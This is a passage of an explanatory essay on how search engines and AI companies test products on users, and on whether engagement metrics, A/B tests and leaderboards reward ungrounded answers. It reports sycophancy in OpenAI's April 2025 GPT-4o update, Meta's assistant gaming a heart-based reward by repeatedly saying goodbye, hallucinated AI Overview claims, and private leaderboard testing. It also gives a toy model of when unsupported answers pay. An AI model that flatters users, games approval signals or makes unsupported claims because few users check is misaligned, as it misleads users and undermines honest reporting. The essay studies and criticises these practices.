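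When search results are bad, people search again to find what they want. They also click on more advertisements, which look more relevant beside the bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more at first but loses customers over time.

A company's overall evaluation criterion is the measure it uses to decide whether to launch a change. It can be a single number or a weighted combination of several. Companies have to rely on this criterion because engineers are poor at predicting what will work. At Microsoft, only about a third of the ideas tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. If the criterion is bad, a company can launch one harmful change after another.

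To find a better criterion, Kohavi and colleagues broke the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users in an experiment can't show whether they are satisfied, because the experimenters set that number when they divide people into groups. Queries per session is ambiguous, since it can fall because people found the answer sooner or because they gave up. The remaining measure is sessions per user, which should rise if satisfied people come back more often.

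Suppose 1,000 users each have ten sessions a month with two queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug then raises queries per session to 2.3 and lowers sessions per user to 9.6. The total rises by about 10%, to 22,080, and the problem shows only in the drop in sessions. If users later cut back to eight sessions each, the total falls to 18,400, leaving the company worse off than before the bug.

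Bing made sessions per user a key part of its evaluation criterion. Kohavi and colleagues recommended raising revenue per user only in ways that don't reduce measures such as sessions per user.

### Making results worse on purpose

Microsoft researchers also tested how quickly people react to worse results. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a 47-day experiment in early 2011 with 2.2 million US users of a large search engine. About half of them got an older, less sophisticated ranking algorithm, which changed at least one of the top ten results for almost every query, though often not the top three. With the older algorithm, people who searched for "yahoo email" got Yahoo's home page, followed by an eHow article and a Wikipedia page.

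On the first day, users given the worse algorithm had to work harder, entering over 2% more unique queries per session than the control group. But sessions per user, the measure Bing had chosen for its reliability, rose for three days, then gradually fell. The decline took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. A company using this sensible measure could still have launched the worse algorithm if it had stopped the test after three days.

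The average effect was small. Over the whole experiment, people with the worse algorithm used the search engine on 0.3% fewer days, and they were no more likely to abandon it.

This average includes many people who hardly noticed a difference. Song and colleagues picked out about 450 queries for which human assessors had rated the new top three results much worse, and followed some 5,000 people who first entered one of them after the third week. Within days, these people had 5% fewer sessions than similar people in the control group, and the gap peaked at 20%. They also entered up to 40% more queries for a known site, such as Facebook. They seem to have kept using the search engine for easy tasks while losing confidence in it for harder ones.

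People react to bad results, but the reaction can be slow and hard to detect. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so detecting an effect a tenth as large with the same confidence would take 100 times as many people, or 220 million. Unsupported claims could easily have an effect that small if most readers never notice them.

Clicks were an earlier sign of changes in usage than session counts. Song and colleagues trained a model to predict whether frequent users would have more or fewer sessions the following week, and it was right about 72% of the time. The number of clicks was the most useful signal, while past session counts alone predicted little better than chance.

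### Google's quality study

Google ran a similar test in 2020, which later became evidence in an antitrust case. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), the company degraded several large parts of its ranking system for about three months. These parts included Navboost, which records the results people clicked on for each query, and a component that handles synonyms.

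The study tested a one-point drop in Google's information satisfaction (IS) score, which is based on human raters' judgments. The drop was associated with a fall of only 0.66% to 0.99% in global search revenue. For scale, Google's Pandu Nayak testified that removing all of Wikipedia from the search engine would lower the IS score by about half a point.

The judge, Amit Mehta, inferred that Google could make its search engine significantly worse without losing much revenue. He treated this as evidence of monopoly power, because a company with serious competitors would expect customers to leave. His ruling relied more on Google's market share of about 90% and the barriers facing new competitors.

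The loss was small as a percentage of revenue but large in dollars. Google reported over $162 billion in revenue from search and related services in 2022, so a loss of 0.66% to 0.99% would be about $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion a year, enough to justify employing people to prevent it. One passage of the opinion goes too far when it says that Google "would not lose search revenue" if it significantly reduced quality.

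Ryan Moulton, a Google engineer who said he had set up the experiments, objected publicly in May 2025. He wrote that the judge had mistaken big numbers for small ones and that people attempt fewer tasks when search results get worse, according to the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable. He also argued that the quality and growth measures were both so noisy that comparing them understated how closely they were related.

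Moulton was defending his employer and his own work. He said he had never seen the effect on advertising revenue, because Google keeps such figures from people who work on search. His claim is therefore about how much people use the product, unlike the judge's figure, which is about money.

Both could be right. The Bing bug showed that worse results can increase advertising clicks, so a small loss of revenue could hide a larger loss of activity. Another reason for caution, according to Nayak, is that a much larger drop in quality might drive away disproportionately more people.

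In a filing after the trial, quoted at length in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve* (2024), Google said that its search quality had "continuously improved" over 25 years and that it set annual goals for raising its IS score. Google's claim is compatible with the judge's inference, since a company can keep improving a product even if it could get away with making it worse. But the evidence for improvement is reliable only to the extent that the IS score accurately measures search quality.

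### Why search engines pay human raters

Bing researchers Craswell and Radlinski explain why a search engine needs both user behaviour and trained raters. Someone who types "florida songs" may want songs about Florida or songs by the rapper Flo Rida. A paid rater can only guess which, but the user's clicks will show it. A user may also be happy with an abandoned health blog and never learn that a national health institute had published the same information, but a rater with detailed guidelines on page quality can mark the blog down.

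Google also combines click data with human ratings. Its Navboost system learns from 13 months of users' clicks, while raters judge results and compare them with those of competitors such as Bing. Before launching a change, Google looks at how people behave in live experiments.

Raters can also misjudge results. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (Oard, 2023), given for the plaintiffs in the antitrust case, quotes internal Google documents warning that raters may not understand technical queries and don't always pay enough attention to how recent a result is. One document told staff to treat the score as "an approximation of user utility."

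Oard also pointed out that Google trains parts of its ranking system on rater scores, which he called "teaching to the test". He argued that the scores therefore exaggerate Google's lead over Bing, which doesn't train on them. The same objection applies to the claim of continuous improvement. If Google sets targets for a score and trains its system to raise it, some of the increase may come from fitting the raters' habits.

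Raters are probably the part of search engines' experience most useful for grounding AI answers, because a company can pay them to look for problems that users miss. They would need different instructions, though. A search rater judges whether a page is good and answers the query, but a rater checking an AI answer would also have to compare each sentence with the page it cites.

### What news is worth to Google

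In a more recent experiment, Google tested the effect of removing an entire type of source. *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content* (Liu, 2025), written by an economist at Google, describes how the company hid news publishers' results from 1% of its users in Belgium, Croatia, Denmark, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, with another 1% as a control group. It also removed the publishers from Google News and from Discover, a personalised feed of articles. The experiment ran from 14 November 2024 to 31 January 2025 and covered 13,409 web domains. The table shows the changes over the experiment's last four weeks.

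| Product | Daily users | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Search | -0.77% | +0.02% (not significant) |
| Discover | -5.47% | -2.03% |
| Google News | +1.54% (not significant) | Carries no advertising |
| All Google products | Not reported | -0.03% (not significant) |

Google lost some of its daily search users but no measurable search revenue. Liu attributes this to people using Google less for news while still using it for commercial searches, which bring in the money.

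Google had an interest in this result. EU copyright law gives publishers rights over extended previews of their articles, and Google had licensing agreements with more than 4,400 publications. It had said that research on the value of news would guide future negotiations, so a value close to zero strengthens its position. Google also designed the experiment and redacted parts of the charts. But random assignment is a strong method, and Google reported the loss of users, which doesn't help its case.

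The experiment also can't rule out a loss of almost half a percent in search revenue, because the 95% confidence interval runs from -0.48% to +0.52%. Discover was still losing users when the experiment ended, and a curve fitted to the data levelled off at a loss of 7.3%. Because the test covered 1% of users, it can't show what would happen if Google removed news for everyone and the public heard about it.

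The experiment also doesn't show that Google could do without reliable sources in general, because news publishers aren't the only ones. Wikipedia remained available and was among the sites that gained the most clicks, along with YouTube and Facebook.

The experiment shows that people can value a source that earns a company nothing. Removing news reduced the number of daily users, but a company that looked only at search revenue would see no reason to keep it. The same could happen with an assistant funded by advertising, if well-sourced answers matter most on topics that advertisers don't care about, such as politics or history.

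However, the users in this experiment could notice that something was missing. A person who searches for a newspaper's report and can't find it knows that the search failed. If an assistant instead gives a plausible but unsupported answer, the same person may be satisfied with it.

### From links to answers

Google gradually began to answer questions on its own results page. Featured snippets, which it introduced in the mid-2010s, quote a passage from a web page in a box above the other results. Because Google copies the text, a snippet is nearly always grounded, but it can still be false. In 2017, when people asked whether Barack Obama was planning a coup, Google showed a snippet from a conspiracy site suggesting that he was.

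AI Overviews reached US users in May 2024, as Toniolo (2026) notes in *Affidarsi ai risultati dell'IA per le ricerche su Google*, an article for the Italian fact-checking site Facta. They combine several pages into new text instead of quoting one. They can repeat a bad source, as snippets did, but they can also make claims that none of their sources contain. Soon after the launch, an overview recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit, so the advice was grounded in a sense, but in a terrible source. Similar problems have persisted. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) presents research from an Australian university centre on overviews that support such theories.

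When Google launched AI Overviews, it said that people who had them used its search engine more and were more satisfied with their results. The Bing bug shows why an increase in searching is hard to interpret. The randomised experiment on clicks that Xu and colleagues cite found that AI Overviews increased searches that ended without a click by 33% but did not increase users' reported satisfaction. The findings on satisfaction may differ because Google and the researchers asked different people at different times.

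Even a real rise in satisfaction would be weak evidence of greater accuracy. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a dataset of searches in which a pop-up asked people to rate the AI overview from one to five. The researchers treat these ratings as the correct answers for a system that predicts satisfaction. That makes sense for their purpose, but someone who believes a false overview may give it a five.

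Google has also claimed that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because they draw on web pages, in a statement quoted by Xu and colleagues. Independent tests support this only in part. In Oumi's study for the *New York Times*, the cited sources supported 67% of the individual claims in overviews that Gemini 3 wrote.

Google objected that the test questions are unlike real searches and that some of the reference answers are wrong. It prefers a smaller, corrected set made by its own researchers. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about 3%. This largely answers the objection about wrong reference answers, but not the one about real searches, because the corrected set uses the same kind of question.

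Oumi's method may also have made grounding look worse than it was, because it checked claims mainly against the passages that the overviews linked to, and Gemini may have used other parts of those pages. Xu and colleagues collected the full text of the cited pages and used trending searches. They found that 11% of claims lacked support, compared with 33% in Oumi's test.

According to beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, the *New York Times* calculated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on more than five trillion searches a year. That figure seems to assume that every search produces an AI overview. In Xu and colleagues' sample, only 13.7% did, which would reduce the total to about seven million an hour at the same error rate.

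Xu and colleagues also found that the sites cited in AI Overviews were, on average, more credible than those in the ordinary results on the same page. But a source's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claim. This suggests that finding better pages, which search engines have spent decades learning to do, won't by itself make answers more grounded.

### Measuring success without clicks

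Direct answers also deprive search companies of their best early warning that users may return less often. In Microsoft's experiment, a fall in clicks helped predict which users would do so. Now a user who doesn't click may have found the answer in the overview or given up, and people rarely open an overview's sources in either case.

Search engineers use the term "good abandonment" when a user leaves without clicking because the results page already met their need. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a new metric meant to predict it. In one experiment with a new ranking model, clicks improved but predicted good abandonment declined, so the two measures would have supported opposite decisions.

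The metric's developers tested it against sessions per user in 12 randomised experiments. Fourteen years after the article on the Bing bug, engineers still check new measures against how often people return. The developers warn that agreement between the two metrics doesn't prove that either one identifies satisfaction. Neither would be expected to detect a false answer that users believed. The search would look successful that day, and users who never discovered the mistake would have no reason to return less often.

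### How far the comparison with assistants goes

Some lessons carry over directly to AI assistants. An extra message is as ambiguous as an extra query, because the user may be interested or may not have got a usable answer. A change that drives people away later can also look good in a test that lasts a few days. And if users can't judge a source, a company has to pay someone who can.

The financial incentives for AI assistants are partly different. Bad results raised Bing's revenue because advertisements appeared beside them. A subscriber who has to ask an assistant the same question three times pays nothing extra and uses more of the company's computing power. A company that funds its assistant through subscriptions therefore has less to gain from obvious failures than a search company does, but one that relies on advertising could have much the same incentive as Bing.

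Google's losses may also have been small because it was hard for people to leave. Google paid to be the default search engine on most phones and browsers, and many people never change the default. Unhappy users of a chat assistant may find it easier to try another one. However, Bing had a much stronger competitor in 2011, and if Microsoft's experiment was on Bing users, they did not abandon it at a higher rate when its results got worse.

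A company is also more closely tied to an answer it wrote than to a page it linked to. In June 2026, for example, a German court held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews, as Bonk (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*.

The most important difference is that users can spot an irrelevant search result more easily than an unsupported answer. Someone looking for Yahoo's email page knows at once that an eHow article is the wrong result. But a statement that a herbal extract is safe to take every night looks like an answer whether or not the trial supports it. A search engine can therefore get more return visits by showing relevant results, but an assistant would get more by grounding its answers only if users later found out which answers had been unsupported and blamed the assistant for them.

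## What do AI companies measure when they test a model on users?

In May 2025, a few days after withdrawing an update that flattered users, OpenAI published a detailed account of how it tests ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows that the company looked at how people used the product, as search engines do, but also asked them which answers they liked. Before releasing an update, it ran four kinds of check:

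| Check | What it covered | Could it catch an unsupported claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Only if a test compared answers with sources, and OpenAI mentioned none that did |
| Expert trials, or "vibe checks" | Whether the model's behaviour felt right to experienced staff | Only if a tester knew the subject or opened the source |
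| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Possibly, because some tests measured hallucinations |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use | Only if users noticed the claim and reacted |

The hallucination tests came closest to checking groundedness, but OpenAI used them "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". They can also miss claims that are true but unsupported. A version that went beyond its sources more often could therefore have reached the public if users liked it, although OpenAI reported no such case.

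A/B tests are especially likely to miss unsupported claims. Suppose, using invented rates, that a new version adds an unsupported detail to 1,000 answers. If readers notice one in 50 of these details, and one in ten of those readers clicks thumbs-down, the company gets two extra thumbs-down clicks. If the details also earn a thumbs-up on 1% of the same answers, it gets ten extra thumbs-up clicks, and the new version looks better. When few people open the sources, a small gain in appeal can easily outweigh the complaints.

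### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. For an update that April, OpenAI changed how it used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

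Testing each change separately can easily miss this problem. Suppose the original rewards score a candid answer 0.4 points higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes adds 0.25 points to the flattering answer's score. Either change alone leaves the candid answer 0.15 points ahead, but both together put it 0.1 points behind, so training starts to favour flattery.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested a ChatGPT update, drawing on the *New York Times*'s interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers created many versions of the update and ran A/B tests on the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought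 HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Users liked a version called HH, but some of OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about it, and the company had to decide whether to hold it back. It followed the users' preference and finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April.

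Complaints began right away. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI said in its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

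This is strong evidence that in 2025 user approval could decide a launch at OpenAI, even when some of its experts had doubts. But the problem was flattery, and OpenAI did not report any change in how well sources supported ChatGPT's answers. The quick rollback also doesn't show that the public would force a company to fix poor grounding, because extravagant flattery is much easier to spot than an unsupported claim.

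Public pressure also didn't remove all the flattery. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. These included GG, the March version that OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI kept GG because returning to an older version would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

Frequent use can also be a sign of harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital, and three died. For some people, the chatbot became an echo chamber that they returned to for many hours every day. A company that treats return visits as a sign of usefulness would have counted them as very satisfied users.

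### Return visits and user signals

In an August 2025 post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI said that it does not aim to hold people's attention and that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came for. But it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

Return visits were already an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company missed a separate target of one billion weekly users by the same date, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

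Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman declared a "code red" on 1 December 2025 and moved staff from other projects to ChatGPT. The *Wall Street Journal*'s *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that his memo asked for "better use of user signals". These signals include one-click feedback from users, as opposed to evaluations by professionals.

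OpenAI had relied on such signals to train GPT-4o. ChatGPT asked users to choose between two responses millions of times a day, and the company turned their choices into training data. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization", according to a passage of the article quoted on the blog ziyunli.

With that much data, a company can detect tiny preferences. In a sample of a million choices, the standard error of an even split is only 0.05 percentage points, so a preference of 50.2% would be four standard errors from even. Training could then amplify that preference, whether people were responding to a better explanation or an invented detail.

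According to the same passage, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal science and reasoning tests, but the approach greatly increased daily use. "It was not a small, statistically significant bump, but like a 'wow' bump," one person who worked on the model told the newspaper. Engineers kept using the signals for later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

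These reports suggest that a model can become much more popular without becoming measurably more capable. They don't show that GPT-4o became less accurate or less grounded. Users may have liked clearer writing or better everyday advice, which tests of science and reasoning would not measure. The reports also rely on unnamed insiders, whose accounts outsiders can't check.

OpenAI confirms that its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, and employees told the *Times* that users of HH came back more often. For OpenAI, this partly supports some commentators' inference that AI companies' A/B tests mainly select for retention, meaning the share of users who come back. But the company has not explained how much weight it gives return visits in an ordinary launch, and its practices don't show what Google or Anthropic does.

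OpenAI has also withdrawn a model for reasons other than user preferences. In June 2025, it removed a new version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, after less than a week because its automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

### How users reacted to GPT-5

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The newsletter Platformer found GPT-5 clearly better at coding and creative writing, and said it seemed to hallucinate less. But thousands of users reportedly complained, many because they missed the older model's personality, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within five days, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) attributes the backlash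 to GPT-5's colder manner.

The protest had several causes, so it does not by itself show that people chose a pleasant model over an accurate one. Some users thought GPT-5's answers were worse. OpenAI (2026) later explained that others needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model. People may also object to losing a familiar product without warning, whatever replaces it.

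OpenAI said feedback from GPT-4o's supporters directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates this was about 100,000 people.

The 0.1% figure suggests that few people were attached to GPT-4o itself, but it is weaker evidence of how many wanted a warm assistant. Only paying users had regained access to GPT-4o, so the share among them must have been higher. By then, OpenAI had also given the newer models some of the qualities people missed.

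The episode is therefore good evidence that users can push a company to make its models warmer. The added warmth might make answers less accurate, as happened when Ibrahim and colleagues trained models for warmth, but a company can work on accuracy at the same time.

OpenAI seems to have done both with a later update. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its announcement from March, the company said that the new version of ChatGPT's most-used model reflected user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow. It refused fewer questions and gave fewer unnecessary caveats. It also hallucinated less in two internal tests:

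| Test | Reduction in hallucinations with web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-stakes questions, in fields such as medicine, law and finance | 26.8% | 19.7% |
| Conversations in which users had flagged a factual error | 22.5% | 9.6% |

These results count against a simple version of the selection argument, in which making answers more pleasing always makes them less reliable. They don't settle whether the answers became better grounded, because both tests measured hallucinations rather than groundedness. The second test also used conversations in which someone had noticed an error, so it can't cover the kinds of errors that users never notice.

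Another change could have made some claims harder to trace. OpenAI said that relying heavily on web results had sometimes led to long lists of links or loosely connected information, and that GPT-5.3 Instant relied on them less and combined them better with its own knowledge. This may well make answers more useful. It could also make them more accurate but less well supported, as Oumi found when Google switched AI Overviews to a newer model.

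Other updates show that OpenAI responds to users' preferences without simply prolonging conversations. In January 2026, it reduced the time its reasoning model spent on an answer at the standard setting because it had seen that users preferred faster responses. In March, it cut back on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which might have encouraged people to send another message.

### Training for engagement at Chai and Meta

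Companies that make chatbots for entertainment have been more open about training for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes an early experiment on Chai, an app for conversations with AI characters. Researchers built three reward models from users' behaviour and tested them for 30 days against a chatbot without one. By the end, retention was 12.1% higher with the model that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation, 24.7% higher with the one that predicted whether they would accept a response without asking for another, and 30.3% higher with the one that predicted whether they would do both.

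Meta tried something similar with its general assistant, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when a user would give a response a heart, which the app calls a "Love" reaction. They combined this with rewards for helpfulness and safety, then compared three versions of the assistant in an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each.

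| Version | Weight on Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | - | - | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | -4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | -16% | 2.8% |

People often gave a heart when they were ending a conversation, so responses that included "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. Saying "bye" therefore earned a higher reward whether or not the user wanted to leave, and the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye again and again when a user had typed gibberish.

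The version that increased Love reactions the most, by 28%, also had a 16% drop in helpfulness, as scored by a reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences, although Han and colleagues write that they achieved this gain "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". They favoured the moderate version. They did not measure groundedness, and they recommended using the Love score together with separate checks, including one for factuality.

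They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using Meta AI a week or two later. But the effect on retention was probably tiny. Only about 0.1% of responses received a heart, so a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses. In their data, a rise of ten percentage points in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. If that ratio is the share of responses with a heart, and if the relationship is causal, the 28% increase would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

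Meta more clearly trains for engagement with its social characters, which people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them. The researchers relied mainly on trained annotators who chose the more engaging of two responses, because data from users was noisy. They also selected training examples using predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes.

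After the public launch, Nie and colleagues ran a seven-day A/B test for each of eight new versions. Seven increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test during which a user engaged with the product. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all:

depth = total engagement / number of users with any engagement

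Depth can rise when a product gets worse. Suppose half of 100 users send 20 messages a week and the other half send four, an average of 12. If a new model drives away half of the light users and nobody else changes their behaviour, the average among the remaining 75 rises to 14.7. Breadth would fall, so a company needs both measures. Even with both, seven days may be too short to reveal a slow loss of users, as it would have been in Microsoft's experiment with worse search results.

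Version 12, the one failure, shows how a company can misread its own reward model. The reward model scored it higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from users, but in only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that training has gone too far. This guards against wrong predictions of what users like, but it would not help if users really liked inaccurate answers.

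These characters are a poor model for an assistant that answers factual questions. Nie and colleagues note that users expect assistants to be knowledgeable and truthful, while the characters are for entertainment and social connection. They used standard benchmarks to check that the model still did well on factual questions. Their main measures of its responses included length, emojis, preachiness and needless refusals, but not whether claims were supported.

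### Competing for votes on public leaderboards

AI companies also test models on people who may not be their customers. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) shows visitors answers from two anonymous models and asks which is better, then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to rank the models from these votes. A high rank is good publicity, so companies have a reason to build models that win votes, even if they don't train directly on their own users' choices.

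Voters may favour a model because its answers are longer or have more formatting, so LMArena introduced a correction for style. The method resembles Miroyan and colleagues' analysis of Search Arena. For length alone, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(sA - sB + b × d)))

Here d is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and b is how strongly voters reward length. If model A wins 60% of its votes against B, its lead is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If A's answers are one unit longer and b is 0.334, as on Search Arena, only about 0.07 of that lead remains after correcting for length. A's expected share of the votes at equal length is then about 52%.

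A style correction reduces the advantage of padding answers, but it doesn't separate supported sentences from invented ones of the same length. It can also overcorrect, because a longer answer may win by containing more useful information, and some of that advantage would be counted as style.

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard, which puzzled people who had tried the public version. The news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* explains that Meta may have entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a custom model optimised for human preference, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version to the leaderboard.

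Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that the problem went well beyond one model. It found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that even limited extra data from the site could improve a model's performance on ArenaHard, a test that uses similar questions, by up to 112% in relative terms.

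In a passage that Willison quotes, the researchers say they began the study after submitting their own model, Aya Expanse, to the leaderboard and noticing that it appeared in fewer comparisons than commercial models did. That gave them a grievance, but it doesn't affect the count of Meta's private versions.

LMArena's operators rejected the findings. According to The Decoder, they called private testing a legitimate way to find the version people like best, and said that if it helps companies optimise for millions of people's preferences, that is "a positive thing". *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, disputes a simulation in which testing 20 versions raised a company's score by 100 points. In the rebuttal's own simulation, entering the same model 50 times made a negligible difference.

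Both simulations could be right, because the gain from picking the best version depends on how much the versions differ. The best of 27 scores is typically about two standard deviations above the average. If the versions are identical and random error has a standard deviation of five points, picking the best adds about ten points, enough to win 51% of votes instead of 50%. If the versions differ with a standard deviation of 20 points, picking the best adds about 40 points, enough to win about 56% of votes.

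Real differences between model versions matter more to the selection argument than lucky scores. A lucky score misleads people about which model is best but doesn't change how any model behaves. When versions really differ, a company can use private testing to find and release the one voters like best. Whether this makes answers less grounded depends on what voters reward, and on Search Arena they gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones.

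LMArena has since tightened its rules. The policy that Arena (2026) published in April requires a company to confirm in writing that the version it tests before release is identical to the one it intends to release. This stops a company from winning votes with one model and releasing another, so a company that wants a high rank has to release the version that voters liked.

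## Does competition reward or punish ungrounded answers?

If users left for a rival whenever an assistant made unsupported claims, competition would punish those claims even when every rater and A/B test had missed them. Whether users leave depends on what they can find out about the assistant's answers and how much effort that takes.

### Lemons and credence goods

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, where Americans call a bad one a lemon. If half the cars for sale are worth $10,000 to a buyer, half are lemons worth $4,000, and buyers can't tell them apart, they will pay at most the average, $7,000. If the owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they keep them, and only lemons remain for sale. Once buyers realise this, they offer no more than $4,000. Nobody sells a good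 car, even though buyers would pay up to $10,000 for one they knew was good.

Searching, reading and checking sources to ground an answer also costs money. If users can't see the difference, a company can't charge more for well-grounded answers, and a rival that skips the expense can spend the money on speed or style. The comparison with cars isn't exact, because an AI company lets a good assistant get worse rather than withdrawing it from sale. Many people also pay nothing for their assistant, so they have no falling price to alert them to lower quality.

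Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Medical treatment and car repairs are standard examples. Some AI answers are credence goods, but others soon face a test:

| Answer | When does the user find out if it was wrong? |
|---|---|
| A computer program | Within seconds if it crashes, perhaps never if it has a security flaw |
| A shop's opening hours | On arrival |
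| Advice on a tax return | Perhaps years later, if the tax authority objects |
| A summary of a medical trial | Probably never |

Someone who takes the herbal extract and sleeps badly learns almost nothing about the summary that recommended it, because everyone has bad nights. But they could check whether the summary was grounded by reading the trial it cites. A link to the source lets buyers inspect part of what would otherwise be a credence good, so competition could reward grounding if enough buyers checked.

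### When does an ungrounded answer pay?

A toy model shows how many is enough. Suppose that an ungrounded answer earns a company an extra amount g from each user who doesn't check it, because the answer costs less to produce or pleases them more. The company loses an amount d from each user who checks, finds the problem and trusts the product less. If a share q of users check, the ungrounded answer pays when

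(1 - q) × g > q × d

which is the same as

q < g/(g + d)

With g = 1 and d = 10, the threshold is 1/11, about 9%. In Pew's data, people clicked on a source cited in an AI summary in only 1% of visits. Even if every click were a thorough check, the company would gain 0.99 and lose 0.10 per user. At that rate, grounding would benefit the company only if d were more than 99 times g.

Users who check carelessly and miss the problem help the company in the same way as users who don't check. If 15% of users check and half of them miss the problem, only 7.5% catch it, and the company still gains from giving the ungrounded answer.

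Word of mouth works in the other direction. If each user who catches a problem puts off n other people, and the company loses d from each of them too, the threshold becomes

g/(g + (1 + n) × d)

It falls to about 2% with four other people and to about 1% with nine. A few careful readers could then protect everyone, if others listen to them. That is more likely with an obvious fault, such as ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, than with a claim about sleep that a trial never tested.

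d also depends on what alternatives users have. Losing a subscriber may mean losing years of payments, which could make d far larger than 10. But users who believe every assistant invents things have no reason to switch, and d may then be close to zero. More competitors therefore help only if users can see that at least one is better grounded.

### Advisers who compete on confidence

In experiments reported in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011), people tried to sell advice to buyers who couldn't see its quality directly. They either competed with other advisers or sold to a single customer with no rival present. Advisers were overconfident in both settings, which helped them sell, and competition made them more overconfident. In a third experiment, competition had this effect even when the advisers differed in quality.

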